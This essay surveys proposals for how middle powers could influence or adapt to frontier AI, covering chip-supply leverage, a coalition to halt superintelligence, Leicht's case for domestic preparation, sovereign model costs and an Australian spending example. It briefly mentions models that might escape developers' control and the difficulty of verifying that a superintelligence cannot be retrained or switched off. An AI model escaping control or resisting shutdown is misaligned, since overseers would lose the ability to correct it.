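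Forethought, a research organisation studying how societies might handle very advanced AI, published a proposal mainly about securing access to frontier models. Its author expects American companies to build superintelligence and fears that this would leave other democracies poor and powerless. Under the proposal, middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips and help it stay ahead of China in return for frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. If the United States refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The author admits that this is far outside what governments currently discuss.

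They would also make themselves harder to cut off by hosting data centres for American developers and buying shares in them. Much later, they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access.

In a further stage of the plan, the United States would build its superintelligence to refuse to attack or dominate other countries. The essay acknowledges that this would be hard to verify, because inspectors would have to rule out every way of retraining, replacing or switching off the system. Forethought also wants middle powers to ask for a pause if the United States is heading for total dominance, but thinks the United States may refuse. The plan's central bargain guarantees the supply of chips, so it would speed up American AI development if it affected the pace at all.

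Only the third proposal, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, aims to halt development. Conjecture, an AI company in London, wrote it with the campaign group ControlAI. The paper summarises an agreement that countries could start without either superpower. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country outside the agreement pursued more dangerous research, all members would respond together, first with stricter export controls, then targeted sanctions, broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

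The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. On rough figures for 2025, the EU and India together would just meet both conditions. They would bring in ASML and Zeiss, but not TSMC, the Korean memory makers or the Japanese chemical companies. Each new member is meant to make it harder to stay outside, until one superpower joined and the other felt it had to follow.

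The proposal's strength is that it addresses the problem in the earlier calculation. A chip embargo alone would leave developers with plenty of computing power, so a coalition that wants a complete halt needs stronger measures. The same groups had already accepted, in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, that a superpower could eventually replace the missing suppliers. But the proposal depends on measures that no middle power has shown any sign of supporting.

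### Would a coalition hold?

Leicht respects the honesty of the Conjecture and ControlAI plan but thinks it could not win support, because it offers members no way to back out and rewards anyone who defects. He accepts that suppliers of chips and machines have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal".

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are each deciding whether to withhold supplies. Each country that withholds slows AI a little more, which is worth 4 points to each of the three. But the country that withholds also loses 6 points through lost sales and American retaliation.

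| How many of the other two withhold | Score for withholding | Score for selling |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 8 |
| One | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 |

If all three withhold, each scores 6. But each would score 2 points more by selling, whatever the others do, so all three sell and score 0. The United States and China face the same problem in their race.

The members could deter each other from selling by punishing anyone who does. A penalty worth 3 points, such as losing access to the other members' markets, would make withholding the better choice here. But the United States could then offer a defector something worth more than 3 points, such as lower tariffs or early access to models. For South Korea, American protection against North Korea is probably worth more than any penalty the Netherlands could impose. Chatham House describes a strategy in which a middle power commits fully to one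 superpower in exchange for guaranteed access and security, and a wavering supplier would find that offer very attractive.

The example is too pessimistic in treating each supplier's contribution as separate. Making a chip requires every step, so a Dutch refusal to sell machines would eventually block new advanced factories even if Japan and South Korea kept selling. The Netherlands could cut off the machines on its own, but it would need a coalition to share the retaliation, which the United States could otherwise direct entirely at one small country.

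The Dutch government's recent experience is discouraging. In the autumn of 2025 it issued an order taking control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's chips, European carmakers began to run short, and the government suspended the order after seven weeks. China had this leverage even though Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips and the Netherlands doesn't depend on China for its security.

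Even coalitions backed by a superpower have failed to stop some prohibited sales. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee that restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Yet in the 1980s a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) uses CoCom's history to explain why controls on China are so hard to coordinate today. A coalition against the United States would lack the country that held CoCom together, and many of its likely members have already joined an American-led coalition. Kerry reports that 24 governments support Pax Silica, the Trump administration's declaration on AI supply chains.

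### Could the threats make things worse?

A threat to cut supplies gives a developer a reason to hurry. If the United States expected an embargo in two years, it would probably stockpile chips, subsidise factories at home and train its largest models while it could still expand. These investments would remain even if the threat was never carried out, and the suppliers would have less leverage next time.

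Forethought's threat could also add to the race. If middle powers carried it out, China, which is behind, would get advanced chips and machines that it cannot buy now, and would speed up. If a coalition slowed only the United States, American politicians would see China catching up and might drop safety measures to stay ahead. A coalition would therefore have to stop its members from supplying either country, but it could do little about the chips China makes for itself.

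The military risks are harder to judge. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews a theory that great powers will use cyberattacks or even missiles against each other's AI data centres if they think a rival is about to build superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* warns that a country about to lose the race might strike first. An embargo could make such an attack come sooner by suddenly changing who is ahead.

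The Conjecture and ControlAI plan tries to reduce the danger of miscalculation by stating in advance which research would trigger which response. Clear rules may help with sanctions, but they help much less with the claim to self-defence. Most governments would not accept that a training run is an armed attack, and the United States would presumably treat a strike on a data centre as the start of a war. Forethought's kill switches have the same problem, and the proposal lists war and faster racing among the possible harms of making middle powers stronger.

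Suppliers would take less risk if they asked for something smaller than a slowdown. TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, so Taiwan could require each new one to be able to report its location. Some members of Congress already want such a rule to stop smuggling to China, so Washington would accept this request more easily than most. The rule would not slow frontier AI by itself, but Scher and colleagues rely on the same supply bottlenecks to track new chips under any future agreement. Taiwan and the other suppliers could do that tracking without threatening anyone.

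## Should these countries try to influence frontier AI or prepare for its effects?

A government that would suffer too much from withholding chips and doubts that Washington will listen could stop trying to influence frontier AI and prepare for its effects instead. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, recommends this to AI safety campaigners outside the United States and China. His January 2026 essay is the best-developed case against most of the routes to influence, and much of it also applies to governments.

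### Leicht's argument

Leicht relies on four premises:

1. Outsiders have little influence over how American and Chinese companies build AI, and they will have less now that politicians are paying attention to it.
2. Campaigners who keep trying lose credibility at home, because they ask their own governments to spend scarce bargaining power on a global cause.
3. Campaigners have few skilled people and little money, so work on influence displaces other work.
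4. Middle powers face serious harms that they can reduce themselves, and few people are working on these.

He concludes that most campaigners should switch to protecting their own countries. He expects criminals and terrorists to exploit AI first in rich countries whose governments have prepared least. He also worries that American companies will take over work now done by taxpayers elsewhere, leaving governments with unemployed citizens and nothing to tax. Countries that feel they are falling behind might even start wars.

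His remedies include serious national AI strategies and defensive technology, which governments could fund as part of their current rearmament. In a June interview he told Reed (2026) that labour markets should become more flexible, because companies that can't reorganise around AI may later collapse and dismiss everyone. He allows that a middle power that became strong by pursuing its own interests might regain influence over how others build AI.

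### How weak is outside influence?

Leicht is right that outsiders have had little success with costly demands. No foreign government seems to have made a frontier developer slow down, and nobody has tested whether the EU could enforce an expensive rule despite American opposition.

But the failed attempts he lists are laws, treaties, lobbying and threats. He leaves out model testing and research grants, which need much less cooperation from Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic have repaired safeguards after British tests, and OpenAI started reporting breaches faster after Australia publicly questioned it. His first premise therefore seems about right for slowing development but too strong for modest safety improvements that take little effort.

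It is harder to say whether these countries' influence is shrinking. Political attention gives the US government a reason to defend its companies, as Leicht expects. It can also give leaders a reason to negotiate. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which officials working quietly could not have arranged. So far, political attention has produced no binding limit on AI development.

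### Do influence and preparation compete?

Leicht's evidence on credibility comes mostly from his own knowledge of the field. He reports that some safety organisations have moved to work on national sovereignty, but do so quietly and avoid being linked with the rest of the movement. That is plausible, but he offers no survey of officials, and his evidence is about campaigners rather than political leaders. The leaders of 20 countries signed the September Call for rules on frontier models without any obvious political damage at home. Signing required little of them, however, and voters might be much less forgiving if a safety rule led to American tariffs.

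The third premise is also weaker for governments. A campaign group with six employees has to choose between the two aims, but a government tester can serve both with the same work. If an Australian tester finds that a new model can break into a certain kind of web portal, the tester can tell the developer, which may add a safeguard, and the agencies that run such portals, which can repair them. Some government work still serves only one aim, such as a diplomat's drafting of capability thresholds, which doesn't make a hospital more secure.

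Preparation also has limits. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, an interview from the summer of 2026, Leicht says that early access to a model that is good at hacking lets defenders fix their software before attackers get the same model. Early access to a model that can design new pathogens would help much less, he says, because nobody could make and stockpile vaccines against all of them. He adds that the most frightening cases involve models that developers use only internally, which might be stolen or escape control.

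Patching can't protect a country in those cases. If such cases make up much of the danger, someone has to change what happens inside the companies developing AI, and a middle power that gives up on influence is relying on the Americans and Chinese to do it.

Another reply to Leicht is that a small chance of preventing a worldwide disaster may be worth more than a good chance of preventing some local harm. He anticipates this, and answers that the economic and strategic problems are extremely important too, and that nobody has got far in persuading smaller governments to treat human extinction as a national priority. That describes the politics fairly, but it doesn't settle which choice would do more good. That depends on how small the chance is, and on whether an attempt could make things worse.

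### What changed after January

Leicht wrote before the main events of 2026, some of which support his argument. Winter-Levy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Anthropic extended access to Mythos to institutions in fifteen partner countries, and less than two weeks later the US government cut off all foreign users. No ally had provoked the cutoff, and a government that had spent the spring preparing for an interruption would have benefited.

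The case for trying to influence frontier AI grew stronger in the autumn, because people inside the American industry began asking for a slower pace. Leicht's position also became more specific. In March he had called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", according to the list of posts on Leicht's *Threading the Needle* (2026). In the ChinaTalk interview he still rejected an indefinite pause, but thought there could be a good version of a small, coordinated slowdown, in which companies would shift some computing from training new models to running existing ones.

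He also explained why an agreement with China would be hard. Frontier AI is one of the few areas where the United States has a clear lead, so a pause that covered only AI would give China time to catch up in chipmaking. A fair deal would also have to restrict China's chip industry, and inspectors would struggle to check whether it complied.

His most recent statement on the subject seems to be *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), an exchange with a Carnegie colleague published on 15 September. He said companies would first have to agree on what a slower pace means and how to check it. The US government would then have to permit the arrangement, make it binding on companies that refused, and eventually extend it to other countries. He noted that Trump wasn't interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

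None of this retracts the January argument, since other countries come in only at the end. But Scott Singer adds that companies will need ways to prove they are keeping their promises, and that the science of doing so is still young, which leaves room for middle powers to fund verification research. China's foreign ministry dismissed the American calls for a slower pace as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks this may change if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

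### What would a frontier model of their own cost?

Countries could also try to avoid this choice by building frontier AI themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, an Oxford proposal from 2025, argues that mid-sized economies can't overcome the American lead individually and should act together before that lead becomes permanent.

Leicht's essay *The Moonshot* (2026), written days after the June suspension, estimates what this would take. He describes his figures as guesses that should be right to within an order of magnitude.

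| Item, over four years | Cost in billions of US dollars |
|---|---|
| About 3 million recent Nvidia chips, in secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments to shield voters and industry from higher energy prices and other costs | 80 |
| About 3,000 staff, many from American developers | 65 |
| Existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | 25 |
| Rented computing until the data centres open | 25 |
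| Electricity and grid improvements | 13 |
| American AI agents to help write the first model's code | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

The chips would have roughly four times the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The total is well below the €800 billion that Keynes mentions for a European model, and a group of rich countries could borrow it. He told Reed that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

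Getting chips might be harder than raising the money. The project would need American chips, and a government that has just cut off foreign access to a frontier model is unlikely to help foreigners build an equivalent. Leicht proposes that the members threaten to withhold chipmaking machines and materials if the United States blocks the chip sale. He thinks this could work because the request is modest and Nvidia would lobby for it, but it would use up the members' best bargaining tool. He expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely to join, and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would do so reliably, because they depend so much on American protection.

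Leicht also rejects the cheaper option of having a company that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, such a company can't copy them, and its product won't be good enough to matter. If the United States keeps selling them, buying is cheaper. This argument is persuasive for the two extremes but leaves out a likely middle case, in which access stops for a few weeks at a time. A weaker model that a hospital could keep using would then be quite valuable.

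He doesn't expect any of this to happen. In *The Future’s Not Set*, the blogger guywj calls the essay the best thing written on the subject but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

### Do today's programmes buy a voice, access or another racer?

Current national programmes are far too small to produce a frontier developer. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, called "gigafactories". The Commission offered up to €10 billion in public money and hoped for at least €20 billion from private investors. Together, these sums would cover about 7% of Leicht's estimate, and the first sites are unlikely to open before mid-2028.

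Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, set up in 2025, had up to £500 million, about 0.1% of his figure. Canada promised C$2 billion for computing in 2024, which together with its support for Cohere comes to about 0.5%. Britain's most powerful public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

These programmes give governments very little influence over how OpenAI or Google trains a model. Their main contribution to safety is indirect, because a public supercomputer lets academics do research they can't do with commercial models.

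They are more useful to governments as insurance. The US government can order a company to stop serving foreign users, but it can't remotely delete a model that a Canadian hospital has downloaded and runs on Canadian machines. The hospital would be using a weaker model, and would still need American chips to replace its old ones. Japan's Noetra, a project backed by 44 companies and organisations to build AI for robots and factories, also depends on American chips, and plans to use about 27,500 from Nvidia.

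Brookings accepts this kind of partial dependence and recommends "modular sovereignty", under which countries keep control of the parts of AI that matter most to them and buy the rest. The strategy would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and similar services, where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. Governments would create the market themselves. EU public authorities could promise trusted suppliers part of the roughly €2 trillion they spend on goods and services each year, which is 200 times the public money on offer for gigafactories.

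Even this might annoy the US government. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter warning members of Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, against joining "duplicative" initiatives that conflict with it. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone would send the letter.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align itself with the United States or China, share capabilities with other countries, or use models from several countries so that no single supplier can cut it off. Chatham House is more hopeful than Leicht, and thinks careful choices can give middle powers lasting influence over AI's direction. Specialising looks like the most plausible way to gain that influence, though the few countries that already hold a specialised position in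 the supply chain have been reluctant to use it.

Winter-Levy and colleagues reach a similar view by considering how fast the best models will improve and how far ahead of cheap alternatives they will be. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the means and the motive to restrict access, and other countries will need something the Americans can't do without. If the gap stays small, countries will gain more by using cheap models well. They find that a position in the supply chain helps in almost every case.

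A $500 billion project would add another competitor to the race to build frontier AI, which none of today's programmes does. This worry deserves more weight than Leicht gives it in dismissing it as a bad reason for campaigners to hesitate over European AI. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, an extra team can increase the danger. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) lists the pursuit of sovereign AI among the trends that could lead to a race with more participants and a stronger military character.

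A publicly owned developer might find it easier to stop development than a private one, because it would have no outside investors demanding growth. The governments that owned it would have a real say in any agreement to slow down. But if they had just borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars to fund it, they would be reluctant to stop.

### How could one government spend A$100 million?

Suppose Australia has A$100 million to spend over the next four years and is considering putting A$25 million into each of four options. This example roughly assumes costs of A$300,000 a year for a researcher, A$500,000 for a tester with computing, A$400,000 for an official who travels, and A$250,000 to find and repair the weaknesses in one public computer system.

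| Option | What A$25 million buys | Possible benefit | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | About 20 researchers for four years | A safety method that every developer can use | A developer adopts it |
| Testing staff | About 12 testers for four years | Safer models, and advice on which Australian systems to repair first | Companies share models and act on the reports |
| Diplomacy | About 15 officials for four years, though five may be enough | Draft terms that are ready in a crisis | The United States and China come to want an agreement |
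| Domestic defences | Repairs to 100 systems | Fewer and smaller breaches | Attackers don't simply move to systems nobody has repaired |

The benefits of domestic defences are the easiest to estimate. If each system has a 5% chance each year of a breach that costs A$5 million, and repairs halve that chance, repairing 100 systems would save an average of A$50 million over four years, or A$2 for every dollar spent.

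The other options have to match that return. Suppose a worldwide AI disaster would cost Australia a year's economic output, about A$2.8 trillion. Lowering the chance of it by one in a million is then worth A$2.8 million. Research grants with no local benefit would have to lower the chance by 18 in a million. The testers would have to lower it by only 11 in a million if their advice also saved Australian agencies A$20 million. Five officials would cost A$8 million and would have to lower it by about 6 in a million.

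Those numbers are small but hard to judge. In the earlier made-up example, drafting terms in advance raised the chance of a useful agreement by four percentage points. If Australia did an eighth of the work, it could take credit for half a point. If an agreement would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point, the five officials would have reduced the risk by 50 in a million, almost nine times what they need. Someone who shares Leicht's doubts could easily think those figures are a hundred times too high, and would then spend the money on defences.

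Three other assumptions could change the ranking:

- **Whose losses count.** Australia has roughly 1.5% of the world economy. A government that cared equally about everyone's losses would need the officials to lower the chance by only about one in eleven million.
- **What Australia already spends.** In 2022 it announced A$9.9 billion over ten years for cyber operations and signals intelligence. Another A$25 million for defences would barely be noticeable, but it would nearly double the budget of the country's AI safety institute.
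- **Whether influence could backfire.** If the diplomacy had a 1% chance of provoking American trade measures that cost Australia A$2 billion, the expected loss would be A$20 million, more than the A$16 million the officials need to earn.

Testing is the safest choice when a government is unsure about these assumptions, because it has some value even if developers ignore every report. A few officials cost so little that fairly modest hopes are enough to justify them. Research is riskier, and Australia could reduce the overheads by contributing to Britain's programme instead of starting its own. The rest of the budget could go to defences, where cooperation also helps. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes from earlier cyber crises that middle powers do better together. Once one country has worked out a repair, others can use it at almost no extra cost.

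Australia could also offer developers faster approvals and power connections, which would take little of the A$100 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, so developers should value a quick power connection more than most subsidies. Leicht argues, in ASPI's *New Stop the World episode*, that Australia could guarantee its future access to American models by hosting data centres, but "guarantee" is too strong, because in June the US government cut off foreigners regardless of what their countries hosted. Faster approvals would also help developers expand sooner, which is a drawback for a government that wants a slower race. But Australia could gain some safety in return by making those approvals conditional on a register of the chips and early access for its testers.
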